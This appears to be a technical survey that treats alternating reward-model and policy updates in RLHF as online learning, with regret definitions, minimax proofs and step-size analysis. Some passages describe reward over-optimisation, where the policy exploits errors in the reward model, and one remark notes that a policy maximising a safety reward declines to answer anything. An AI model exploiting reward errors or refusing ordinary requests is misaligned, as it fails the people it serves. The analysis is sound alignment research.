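# Alternating reward-model and policy updates as online learning: regret bounds for preference optimisation

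## What is updated in turn, and what does regret measure?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses two models. The reward model learns from the judgements to score any response to a prompt. The language model, called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, then learns to produce responses that score highly. Developers often repeat both steps, so each model trains against a version of the other that will soon change.

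Online learning theory studies repeated decisions whose losses change from round to round. Researchers apply it to preference optimisation by treating the reward model and the policy as two learners and studying how much regret each accumulates. Regret is roughly the gap between a learner's total loss and that of the best fixed choice. Small regret for both learners can yield a guarantee for the averaged policy, which answers using a randomly chosen policy from training. However, papers in this area use the word regret for at least three different quantities, and a good bound on one does not rule out a terrible value of another.

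### From comparisons to scores

An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses to it, and picks one. Most of the theory assumes that the picks follow the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, state it for language models in this form. Every response has a true reward r⋆(x, y), which nobody observes directly, and

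P(y₁ wins against y₂ | x) = σ(r⋆(x, y₁) − r⋆(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no probability, so no amount of data can determine the reward's absolute level. Any claim that a reward model is accurate must therefore be about differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

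Fitting the reward model means finding the function r under which the observed choices are most probable, or equivalently minimising the negative log-likelihood

−Σ log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

over all the comparisons. A reward model that scores the two responses equally pays log 2, about 0.69, on that comparison. If it puts the eventual winner 2 points ahead it pays 0.13, and if it puts the winner 2 points behind it pays 2.13.

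### From scores to a policy

With a reward model in hand, one could simply look for the policy with the highest expected score. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give a reason not to: the policy that maximises a safety reward tends to decline to answer anything. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy π_ref, normally the language model as it stood before preference training:

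J(r, π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts and over responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the same prompts and responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalises π for differing from π_ref.

This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

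π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into J and rearranging gives, for each prompt, J = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only if π equals π_r, so π_r is the optimum: the reference policy with every response reweighted by exp(r/β). Suppose that the reference policy gives two responses probability one half each and that their rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 1 the optimal policy picks the better one 73% of the time. At β = 0.1 it does so 99.995% of the time.

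Nobody can compute Z for a real language model because it is a sum over every possible response, so practitioners approximate π_r with gradient methods. They can also solve the formula for r to write the reward in terms of the policy, which is how direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids a separate reward model. In *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) grant that the penalty stops the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, but object that it also keeps the policy close to π_ref and generally prevents training from reaching the policy with the highest true reward.

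### The alternating loop

In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), each round of the loop starts by drawing one new prompt, sampling two responses from the current policy and asking a human to choose between them. The algorithm adds the result to the dataset, refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and then solves for the best policy under the new reward model. That policy generates the next pair of responses.

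Here every round uses one new comparison, so the number of rounds T equals the number of comparisons N, but the two counts usually differ. Xiong and colleagues analyse rounds that each add a batch of m comparisons, modelled on developers who released a new model about once a week to collect preferences. N is then mT plus the number of comparisons they started with. Llama 2's developers, for instance, began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout. Ji and colleagues collect no new judgements. Their policy generates new responses in every round, but the human choices come from one fixed dataset, so T can grow while N stays the same.

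The reward model needs repeated updates because it is first trained on the starting policy's responses, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from that starting point. Policy optimisation makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that the reward model overrates because its training data contained little like them. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes a pattern that Gao and colleagues reported in 2022, known as over-optimisation, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as optimisation against a fitted reward continues.

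More data from the starting policy may or may not fix over-optimisation. In the setting of *Iterative Data Smoothing*, where the policy chooses among a finite number K of responses, the likelihood fit leads to the optimal policy in the limit of infinitely many samples, so over-optimisation is a finite-sample problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that even unlimited training data may not bring standard RLHF to an optimal policy. The difference probably lies in what the reward model can represent. With enough data, a model that can score every response separately will score them all correctly, but a less flexible model will favour accuracy on the responses that appear most often in its data. To correct for this, the second paper keeps the old comparisons and reweights them towards the current policy's output before each refit,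 so this loop also needs no new judgements.

Repeating the loop with new comparisons reduces over-optimisation, but with diminishing gains. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and even smaller reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. Over-optimisation fell from round to round, most of all when they trained each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from every round. For most methods the gains tailed off after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. These models are very small by current standards, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

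Developers also have to decide how far to update each model before switching to the other. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared several methods on a 9-billion-parameter model. Their offline method collects all comparisons first, then fits the reward model, then optimises the policy. The periodic method retrains both models from their starting points after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, using all the data gathered so far. The online method makes a small update to the reward model and then the policy after every batch. With an added rule that picks informative pairs for the rater, the online method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what the offline method achieved with 200,000. The selection rule and a change to the policy update contributed to this gain, so it does not measure the effect of alternation alone. The raters were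 also simulated by a larger model whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which probably makes them easier for a reward model to fit than human choices.

### External regret

Each learner in the loop makes a sequence of decisions against a moving target, which is the setting that online learning studies. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces it with a guessing game. In each round an adversary secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the learner's loss is the squared difference. The learner cannot safely rely on a statistical model of the adversary, because the adversary can change its behaviour as soon as the learner does so. Since a small total loss cannot be guaranteed, the goal is a small loss relative to a benchmark.

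That benchmark is the best single choice in hindsight. If the learner plays z₁, …, z_T and the losses turn out to be f₁, …, f_T, then

external regret = Σₜ fₜ(zₜ) − min_z Σₜ fₜ(z).

Suppose the adversary's numbers over three rounds are 1, 0 and 1. The learner first guesses 0.5, then guesses the average of the numbers seen so far, so its guesses are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Its squared errors are 0.25, 1 and 0.25, which total 1.5. The best constant guess, 2/3, would have given a total of 0.67. The learner's external regret is the difference, 0.83, or 0.28 per round.

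A learner is no-regret if its external regret grows more slowly than T, whatever the losses, so that its average regret per round tends to zero. Guessing the running average is no-regret, since Orabona proves that its regret never exceeds 4 + 4 ln T, which is at most about 0.03 per round after a thousand rounds. The losses themselves need not become small. If an adversary keeps alternating between 0 and 1, the best constant guess has a loss of 0.25 in every round, and a no-regret learner's average loss will be about the same.

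The benchmark has a second limitation, which matters more for preference optimisation. As *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) notes, the losses may depend on the learner's actions. External regret measures how another choice would have performed on the losses that actually occurred. It doesn't account for the different responses another policy would have produced, or the different comparisons and reward models that would have followed.

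### Three quantities under one name

For the reward learner, the loss in a round is the negative log-likelihood of that round's human choice. Its external regret is

Σₜ ℓₜ(rₜ) − min_r Σₜ ℓₜ(r), with ℓₜ(r) = −log σ(r(winnerₜ) − r(loserₜ)).

A low value means that the sequence of reward models predicted the choices about as well as the best single reward model could have. It covers only the pairs that annotators saw. (Some methods add a term to this loss that depends on the policy; the definition of regret stays the same.)

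The policy learner faces the sequence of reward models r₁, …, r_T. Leaving the KL penalty aside, its external regret is

max_π Σₜ (E_π[rₜ] − E_πₜ[rₜ]),

the extra score that the best fixed policy would have collected from those same reward models. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a forerunner from outside the language-model literature, asks for precisely this property in its policy step: low regret against any sequence of bounded scoring functions. Whether the functions are correct plays no part in the definition, which makes the property achievable and also limits what it is worth.

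What a developer cares about is the true reward. Cumulative suboptimality adds up, over the rounds, how far the policy fell short of the best one:

Σₜ (J(r⋆, π⋆) − J(r⋆, πₜ)).

Chen and colleagues call this sum regret, and *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) calls it total regret. It is also the usual target in work on online RLHF, which *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes as improving the reward model and the policy in tandem as new comparisons arrive. Chen and colleagues and the count-based paper include the KL penalty in J, while Ji and colleagues measure plain expected reward, so π⋆ refers to a different policy in each definition. Xiong and colleagues use one policy to exploit what the data already show and a second to explore, and they count only the first policy's shortfall.

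Researchers can compute this sum, the cumulative suboptimality, only in simulations, because r⋆ is otherwise unknown. Leonard Savage's objection to the word "regret" applies here. He introduced the idea in 1951 but, according to Orabona's historical notes, disliked the word partly because it might suggest that "the loss necessarily becomes known".

A small example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose one prompt has two possible responses, A with true reward 0 and B with true reward 1. The first reward model reverses these values, perhaps because its data never included B. With no KL penalty, the policy always chooses A, which is optimal under that reward model. The next comparison is between two responses drawn from the policy, so both are A. Every reward model assigns probability 1/2 to each of two identical responses being preferred and has a loss of log 2, so the comparison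 gives no reason to change the reward model, and the next round is the same. Over 1,000 such rounds, the policy learner and the reward learner both have zero external regret, while cumulative suboptimality is 1,000, the worst possible value.

A KL penalty reduces this problem but does not remove it. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, the optimal policy for the mistaken reward model still produces B about once in 22,000 responses. About one in 11,000 comparisons is then between A and B, and B loses 27% of those comparisons.

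The missing quantity is the error of the reward models, and it enters through an identity that Ji and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both use. Without the KL terms, the shortfall in round t is

E_π⋆[r⋆ − rₜ] + (E_π⋆[rₜ] − E_πₜ[rₜ]) + E_πₜ[rₜ − r⋆].

The middle term, summed over rounds, is at most the policy learner's external regret. The first term is large when the reward model underestimates the reward of the best policy's responses, and the last term is large when it overestimates the reward of the current policy's responses. In the example, both errors equal 1 in every round, and improving the policy learner would reduce neither. Because rewards have no absolute level, Ji and colleagues measure both errors relative to the reference policy, which cancels any constant shift.

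Methods differ in how they handle these two errors when fitting the reward model. Pessimistic fitting selects a reward model that explains the comparisons while giving the policy a low estimated value, which guards against overrated responses when the data are fixed. Optimistic fitting favours reward models under which some policy could achieve a high value. In the example, B would get a high score, so the policy would try it and annotators could then compare it. Greedy fitting selects the reward model that best explains the comparisons, without favouring high or low values.

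## How do two regret bounds yield a guarantee for the averaged policy?

In the earlier example with responses A and B, both learners had zero external regret, but the policy never improved. Each learner was pursuing a separate objective. Two regret bounds become useful together when both learners play the same game and one player's gain is the other's loss.

### The game

Write V(π, r) for the payoff when the policy is π and the reward model is r. The policy player tries to make V large and the reward player tries to make it small. For a fixed set of comparisons, a suitable payoff is

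V(π, r) = E_π[r] − E_π_ref[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · L(r),

where L(r) is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons and λ > 0 sets its weight. The reward player can lower V by giving the policy's responses poor scores, but L rises when those scores contradict the annotators. This is pessimistic fitting written as a game. A policy's worst-case value is min_r V(π, r). If the true reward is among the reward models on offer, the policy's payoff under the true reward cannot be lower than that.

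The proof uses the fact that V is concave in π and convex in r. Concavity means that a mixture of policies has a payoff at least as high as the average of its members' payoffs. Convexity means that an average of reward models has a payoff no higher than the average of their separate payoffs. The payoff above has both properties because expected reward is linear in π and in r, KL is convex in π and enters with a minus sign, and −log σ is convex in the difference between two scores. This holds when π is a list of probabilities and r is a list of scores, but V generally has neither property as a function of a neural network's weights.

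The value of the game, v, is the highest worst-case value a policy can guarantee: v = max_π min_r V(π, r). Von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Sion later generalised, gives conditions under which v also equals min_r max_π V(π, r). When the two are equal, a policy that attains the outer maximum and a reward model that attains the outer minimum form an equilibrium.

### The proof

Let π̄ be the averaged policy, and let r̄ be the reward model whose scores are the averages of those of r₁, …, r_T. In terms of V, the two external regrets are

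R_π = max_π Σₜ V(π, rₜ) − Σₜ V(πₜ, rₜ),

R_r = Σₜ V(πₜ, rₜ) − min_r Σₜ V(πₜ, r).

The argument has five steps.

1. min_r V(π̄, r) ≥ min_r (1/T) Σₜ V(πₜ, r). This step averages the policies and relies on concavity in π.
2. min_r (1/T) Σₜ V(πₜ, r) = (1/T) Σₜ V(πₜ, rₜ) − R_r/T, by the definition of R_r.
3. (1/T) Σₜ V(πₜ, rₜ) = max_π (1/T) Σₜ V(π, rₜ) − R_π/T, by the definition of R_π.
4. max_π (1/T) Σₜ V(π, rₜ) ≥ max_π V(π, r̄). This step averages the reward models and relies on convexity in r.
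5. max_π V(π, r̄) ≥ min_r max_π V(π, r) = v, because r̄ is one of the reward models over which the minimum runs.

Putting them together,

min_r V(π̄, r) ≥ v − (R_π + R_r)/T.

If both learners are no-regret, the last term tends to zero and the averaged policy's worst-case value approaches the best possible.

The policy's guarantee can be proved without steps 4 and 5. An equilibrium policy earns at least v against every rₜ, so the best fixed policy in hindsight must also average at least v. The guarantee therefore holds even if r̄ is not an allowed reward model, but it still requires concavity in π. Convexity in r matters for a guarantee about r̄. Since min_r V(π̄, r) is at most v, steps 1 to 4 also give max_π V(π, r̄) ≤ v + (R_π + R_r)/T.

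Wang, Abernethy and Levy (2021), in *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game*, prove a version in which rounds can have different weights. They trace the idea to Blackwell and Hannan in the 1950s and credit Freund and Schapire with popularising it in 1996. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, show that when V is linear in each player's choice, the duality gap of the two averages exactly equals the summed regrets divided by T.

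The guarantee depends only on the sum of the two regrets, so neither learner has to use a particular algorithm. A sufficiently negative regret for one learner can offset a large regret for the other.

### Two responses and two reward models

Consider an example with one prompt, two responses, y₁ and y₂, and no KL penalty. Reward model A assigns 1 to y₁ and 0 to y₂, while reward model B assigns 0 to y₁ and 3 to y₂. The reward player may also blend the two models.

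A policy that chooses y₁ with probability p has expected reward p under A and 3(1 − p) under B. Its worst-case value is the smaller of the two, which is largest when they are equal, at p = 3/4, so the value of the game is 3/4. At equilibrium, the reward player puts weight 3/4 on A and 1/4 on B, which gives either response a reward of 3/4.

Now suppose each player plays a best response to the other's latest move. If the policy has just chosen y₁, the reward player picks B, which gives y₁ zero reward. The policy then switches to y₂, the reward player switches to A, and the policy returns to y₁. The cycle repeats, so the averaged policy chooses y₁ half the time and guarantees only 1/2, however long the players continue.

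Suppose instead that the reward player uses Hedge with η = 0.1, starting from equal weights on A and B, while the policy still best-responds to the current blend. The first blend gives y₁ a reward of 0.5 and y₂ a reward of 1.5, so the policy chooses y₂. Since y₂ has reward 0 under A and 3 under B, Hedge multiplies B's weight by exp(−0.3) and leaves A's unchanged. After four such rounds, A's share of the weight exceeds 3/4 and the policy switches to y₁. Each round of y₁ then multiplies A's weight by exp(−0.1), which offsets a third of the effect of one round of y₂. The policy settles into three rounds of y₁ for every round of y₂.

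After 10 rounds the averaged policy still chooses y₁ with probability 0.50, because of the slow start. The probability rises to 0.72 after 100 rounds and 0.747 after 1,000. Each probability is also the payoff that the averaged policy guarantees at that point.

The general bound is looser. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, analyse this arrangement, with a Hedge-type learner against an opponent that best-responds. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and n pure choices, they show that the learner's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed choice by at most √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T. With two reward models, payoffs of up to 3 and 1,000 rounds, this is 0.114, so the averaged policy guarantees at least 0.636. The run reaches 0.727 at the step size their result prescribes, which is about 0.012 in this example.

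Each of the 1,000 individual policies always chooses a single response, and one of the two reward models gives that response zero reward. No individual policy, including the last, therefore guarantees a reward above zero, so averaging is essential to the result here.

### Why one cautious learner is enough

The policy played its best response in both runs, and only the reward player's behavior differed. When both players best-responded, the policy's payoff alternated between 1 from A and 3 from B, averaging 2. Always choosing y₂ would have averaged 1.5, so the policy's regret was −0.5 per round. The reward player, which always responded to the previous policy, conceded an average of 2. Staying with A would have conceded 0.5, so its regret was 1.5 per round. By Cai and colleagues' equality, the sum of the two regrets, 1, is the duality gap, which is the difference between the 1.5 that y₂ earns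 under the averaged reward model and the 0.5 that the averaged policy guarantees.

The policy's negative regret was no accident. If πₜ is optimal for rₜ, then V(πₜ, rₜ) ≥ V(π, rₜ) for every alternative π. Adding this up over the rounds gives R_π ≤ 0. Wang and colleagues state this as a lemma for any learner that sees the current loss before it chooses. The guarantee then reduces to

min_r V(π̄, r) ≥ v − R_r/T,

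and only the reward player needs a small step, whose size determines how quickly R_r/T shrinks. Moving second is essential, because a best response to the opponent's previous move carries no such protection, as the reward player's regret of 1.5 shows.

Developers who train the policy to convergence after every reward update approximate this best response. If each πₜ comes within ε of the optimum for rₜ, R_π is at most εT and the guarantee is weaker by ε, however many rounds are run. The theory therefore allows large policy updates if they are accurate and the reward model changes slowly. Developers can also reverse the roles by refitting the reward model completely after each small policy step, in which case the policy player needs the regret bound.

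A version of this scheme is common in imitation learning, where a policy learns from an expert's demonstrations. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes "dual" algorithms of this kind. They first update the reward with a no-regret step, aiming for the reward under which the expert most outperforms the mixture of all policies so far. They then optimise the next policy against the updated reward with a full reinforcement learning run.

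Comparing against the whole mixture already steadies the reward player. In the two-response game, suppose the reward player best-responds to the average of all past policies. When y₁'s share of that average is below 3/4, the reward player picks A and the policy answers with y₁. When the share is above 3/4, the reward player picks B and the policy answers with y₂. The share again approaches 3/4. However, best-responding exactly to the history can lead to large regret against a general opponent. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suggest follow-the-regularised-leader, which adds a penalty that damps sudden switches.

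### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations and then finds a policy that does well under it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) applies the two-regret argument to this problem. The payoff is the policy's reward minus the reward of the recorded demonstrations, plus β times the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness). The policy player maximises this payoff, and the reward player chooses a reward that minimises it.

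For a fixed policy, the payoff is affine in the reward, meaning linear plus a constant. The reward models are weighted sums of fixed features with bounded weights, so the reward player can use projected online gradient descent. In each round, it takes a small step against the gradient and, if that step leaves the allowed set, moves to the nearest allowed weights. Zinkevich (2003) showed that the regret of this method over K rounds is at most a constant times √K.

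The policy side is harder. A reinforcement learning solver can find a near-optimal policy for each new reward, but this requires a complete training run in every round. Online reinforcement learning with changing rewards instead makes one incremental policy update per round. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite two such algorithms with policy regret of order √K, one for problems small enough to list every state and action and one for problems with a linear structure. If both players' regrets are of order √K, the error after K rounds is of order 1/√K. The faster 1/n rate in the paper's title refers to the number of demonstrations n, not the number of rounds.

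Their proposition certifies the averaged reward, which corresponds to the r̄ half of the proof above. They note that a similar decomposition gives guarantees for the policy when there is no entropy term. With β > 0, the averaged reward also leads to a single good policy. Let ε = (R_π + R_r)/T, and let π_eq be the equilibrium policy in the preference game defined earlier. The formula for the optimal policy π_r implies that π_eq falls short of the best payoff under r̄ by exactly β · KL(π_eq ‖ π_r̄). That best payoff is at most v + ε, and π_eq earns at least v, so

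KL(π_eq ‖ π_r̄) ≤ ε/β.

Optimising one last policy against the averaged reward model therefore gives a policy close to equilibrium, provided that ε is small compared with β.

Most of this also applies to comparisons. The negative log-likelihood of the annotators' choices replaces the demonstration term, and it is convex in the scores rather than affine. Online gradient descent has the same √K regret for convex losses, as long as the reward model is still a weighted sum of fixed features with bounded weights. A reward model trained end to end has no such bound. The policy problem is simpler in one respect because a robot may have to learn how the world reacts to its actions, whereas adding a token to a text has a known effect.

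Comparison data does not include an expert to copy. With demonstrations, a policy that copies the expert matches it under every possible reward, apart from sampling error, and this gives a lower bound on the value of the game. An annotator's choice shows only which of two responses is better, and both may be poor. The payoff defined earlier therefore uses the reference policy as its baseline, so the guarantee is relative to a model that may not be very good.

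Running more rounds also cannot make up for scarce data. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) bounds the total error by the policy player's regret, the cost player's regret (a cost is a reward with its sign reversed) and a statistical error from the finite number of expert samples. A fixed set of comparisons leaves a similar statistical error, however small the two regrets are. New comparisons can reduce this error, but they change L(r) and therefore the game between rounds, while the proof above assumes the same V in every round.

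### What an averaged language model is

The averaged policy gives each response the probability

π̄(y | x) = (1/T) Σₜ πₜ(y | x).

To sample from the averaged policy, one stores all T models, draws one uniformly at random for each prompt and uses it to generate the whole response. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) similarly defines a mixed policy as one that is drawn at time 0 and followed from then on. Drawing a new model for every token would give a different distribution, because each response would then combine tokens from different models.

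Using the averaged policy means keeping the model from every round. A model with 9 billion parameters takes about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand rounds would need 18 terabytes. Each response needs only one of the models, but all of them must be ready to serve. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) calls the storage and inference costs of keeping past policies prohibitive. Few developers would accept them, and even papers that prove the guarantee depart from the averaged policy in practice. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024), the theoretical algorithm returns the average of the T policies' response probabilities, while the practical one returns the last policy.

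Averaging the weights would produce a single model of the original size, but the proof does not cover that model. In the two-response game, suppose a policy has one parameter s and chooses y₁ with probability σ(s). Three quarters of the stored policies have s = 6.9 and choose y₁ 99.9% of the time. The rest have s = −6.9 and choose it 0.1% of the time. Their mixture chooses y₁ with probability 0.75 and guarantees almost exactly 3/4. A policy with the average parameter, s = 3.45, chooses y₁ with probability 0.97 and guarantees only 0.09.

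Averaging parameters gives the exact average of the models' outputs when those outputs are linear in the parameters. This holds for a table of response probabilities and for a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features, so averaging the weights of such reward models gives r̄ itself. For other models, averaging the parameters is a good approximation if the parameters are close enough together that the outputs are almost linear between them.

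A KL penalty helps to bring the policies together. By the definition of KL, the mixture's payoff exceeds the average payoff of its members by β times their average divergence from the mixture. Step 1 of the proof ignores this surplus. Keeping it gives

(1/T) Σₜ KL(πₜ ‖ π̄) ≤ ε/β.

When the summed regrets per round are much smaller than β, most of the stored policies behave almost alike, so a randomly chosen one is a reasonable substitute for the mixture. Their weights may still differ, since two different networks can compute the same function. Policies from one continuous training run with small updates are more likely to be close in both behaviour and weights.

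*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a practical form of parameter averaging for games between policies. Its Nash-EMA algorithm keeps an exponential moving average of past policy parameters, which gives older policies less weight and avoids storing them. For a neural network, this is a heuristic that the regret argument does not cover, because averaging the parameters need not average the policies' probabilities. Other methods for such games are designed to make the last iterate converge, which would make averaging unnecessary.

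## Why is the step size an inverse square root, and of which count?

The averaged policy's guaranteed payoff is below the value of the game by the players' summed regret divided by the number of rounds, T. For a learner that changes gradually, this regret depends on its step size η. If η is too small, the learner spends many rounds on poor choices, and if η is too large, it overreacts to each round's payoffs. Balancing these two sources of regret gives a step size proportional to 1/√T. The calculation does not bound the error that comes from having too few human comparisons.

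### The Hedge bound

Suppose Hedge has n choices, such as responses for the policy player or candidate reward models for the reward player. In round t, choice i has a payoff gₜ(i) between 0 and 1. Every choice starts with weight 1. Hedge picks choice i with probability pₜ(i), its share of the total weight W. It then multiplies the weight of every choice i by exp(η gₜ(i)), where η is the step size. The proof compares a lower and an upper bound on the growth of W.

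Let G be the total payoff of the best single choice. After T rounds that choice alone has weight exp(ηG), and W started at n, so

log(W_end / W_start) ≥ ηG − log n.

In each round W grows by the factor Σᵢ pₜ(i) exp(η gₜ(i)). By Hoeffding's lemma, any random quantity X between 0 and 1 satisfies log E[exp(ηX)] ≤ η E[X] + η²/8. Applying this to every round gives

log(W_end / W_start) ≤ ηA + η²T/8,

where A is Hedge's own expected total payoff. Combining the two inequalities and dividing by η gives the regret bound

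G − A ≤ (log n)/η + ηT/8.

The sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, at η = √(8 log n / T), and the regret is then at most √(T log n / 2). Freund and Schapire's 1996 bound has the same form, but its leading constant is twice as large.

With two choices and 10,000 rounds, the best step size η is about 0.024 and the regret is at most 59, or 0.006 per round. A step size ten times larger or smaller raises the bound to 297.

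Simple payoff sequences come close to these larger bounds. Suppose choice A always pays 1 and choice B always pays 0. With the step ten times too small, Hedge still picks B with 9% probability after 1,000 rounds, and its regret over the whole run is about 295. Suppose instead that A and B take turns paying 1. Hedge gives A more weight just after A has paid, when B is about to pay. With the step ten times too large, its regret over the whole run is 293. At the recommended step, Hedge's regret is just under 30 on either sequence.

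No other learner could do much better against arbitrary payoffs. Suppose that in each round, one of two choices is chosen by a fair coin flip to have a payoff of 1. Over 10,000 rounds, every learner earns 5,000 on average, while the better choice earns about 5,040, so every learner's expected regret is about 40. This regret also grows as √T.

The formulas assume payoffs between 0 and 1. If payoffs span a range of B instead, the best step size is B times smaller and the regret bound is B times larger. Reward-model scores have no natural unit, so a step size means little without their range.

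Comparing the two formulas also shows that the best η is always four times the bound on average regret. For a bound of 0.05, the step size should be 0.2 regardless of the number of choices, which affects only how many rounds are needed.

Some papers use η for the inverse of the step. Their update maximises the expected payoff minus η times the divergence from the previous policy, which multiplies each probability by exp(g/η). The best η is then √(T/(8 log n)), which grows as √T and is about 42 in the example. The two conventions differ in whether η multiplies or divides the scores inside the exponential. Similarly, the step is the inverse of the penalty coefficient, 1/β, when the reference policy is reset to the latest policy in every round.

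### Gradient steps and runs of unknown length

A reward model with adjustable weights has too many possible settings for Hedge to list, so the usual update is online gradient descent. Let D be the largest distance between any two allowed settings and let M be the largest possible length of a gradient. For convex losses, each step reduces the squared distance to the best fixed setting by at least 2η times that round's excess loss, minus η²M². The squared distance starts at no more than D² and cannot fall below zero, so

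regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηM²T/2.

The best step size is D/(M√T), which gives a regret of at most DM√T. If the reward model is a weighted sum of features, the gradient on one comparison is the difference between the two responses' features times a number between −1 and 0, so M is at most the largest such difference.

Both step sizes require knowing T in advance. If a developer sets Hedge's step for 10,000 rounds but trains for 100,000, the regret bound is 324, compared with 186 for a step chosen for the longer run. With a fixed step η, the bound on average regret stays above η/8 however long training continues.

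A decreasing step size removes the need to know the length of the run, T, in advance. If gradient descent uses ηₜ = D/(M√t) in round t, its regret is at most 1.5DM√T for every T. This is 50% larger than the DM√T bound for a fixed step chosen with T known, but it still grows as √T.

In *Double Duality*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) use both schedules for reinforcement learning with constraints, such as a limit on total cost. Their algorithm finds a new policy in every round and uses gradient steps to adjust the weight of the penalty for violating the constraint. The steps are of order 1/√T if T is known and 1/√t if it is not. To obtain a finite D, they assume that some policy satisfies the constraint by a positive margin, which puts an upper limit on the best weight. This limit multiplies √T in their regret bound.

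### Rounds and comparisons

Li and colleagues' algorithm collects one new episode each round, so their T counts both updates and samples. With a fixed set of comparisons, further updates increase T without adding samples.

Statistical error has a separate inverse square root, in the number of measurements N. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) starts from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the average of N independent measurements between 0 and 1 lies within √(log(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ.

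A bound for imitation learning by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues contains both square roots. The task lasts H steps, the reward player chooses from a finite set of |R| reward functions, and N counts the recorded state-action pairs from the expert. Up to constants, the averaged policy falls short of the expert by at most

H√(log|R| / T) + H√(log(|R|/δ) / N) + misspecification error.

The misspecification error comes from the limits of the available policies, and part of it remains however large T and N become. The table omits this error and divides the other two terms by H. It uses 1,000 reward functions, 1,000 expert samples and δ = 0.05.

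| Rounds T | Optimisation error | Statistical error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Increasing the number of rounds from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the total error from 0.18 to 0.11. Increasing both the rounds and the data tenfold would instead lower it from 0.18 to 0.06. It therefore makes sense to choose T of roughly the same order as N, which makes the total error of order 1/√N. A rate of 1/√N in a paper's abstract may depend on this choice of T.

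A single pass through the data, with one comparison per round, also makes the two counts equal. If the comparisons are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the reward model's loss on each one, measured before training on it, is an unbiased estimate of that model's expected loss on new comparisons. With convex losses, the averaged reward model's expected loss on new comparisons therefore exceeds the best possible by at most DM/√N, with no separate statistical term. This argument fails on a second pass because the reward model has already trained on the comparisons.

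Using m comparisons per round reduces T to N/m, so the bound is √m times larger for the same data, or eight times larger with batches of 64. This factor probably overstates the harm from batching, because a gradient averaged over 64 comparisons is less noisy and the worst-case constant M does not reflect this.

### Group-robust preference optimisation

The distinction between T and N matters in practice for the method in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The method trains one policy for several groups with different preferences and aims to minimise its loss on the worst-served group. The policy learns directly from comparisons, as in DPO, and its opponent is a set of weights over the groups.

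In each round, the algorithm draws one comparison from the pooled data. It multiplies the weight of that comparison's group by the exponential of a step size times the policy's loss on it, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. The policy then takes a gradient step on the same comparison, scaled by the group's new weight. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence over the policy. Both updates divide the loss by the group's share of the data so that small groups are not neglected.

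Ramesh and colleagues prove that the average of the policy's parameters has an expected error of order T^(−1/2). The proof assumes bounded parameters and a convex loss, and the convexity justifies averaging the parameters. These assumptions cover the case where only the last layer of a language model is trained, from a uniform reference policy.

Their bound depends on the dataset's size only through the ratio of N to the number of comparisons in the smallest group. It would tend to zero even for a dataset of ten comparisons, because it concerns the worst group's loss on that dataset, not on new comparisons.

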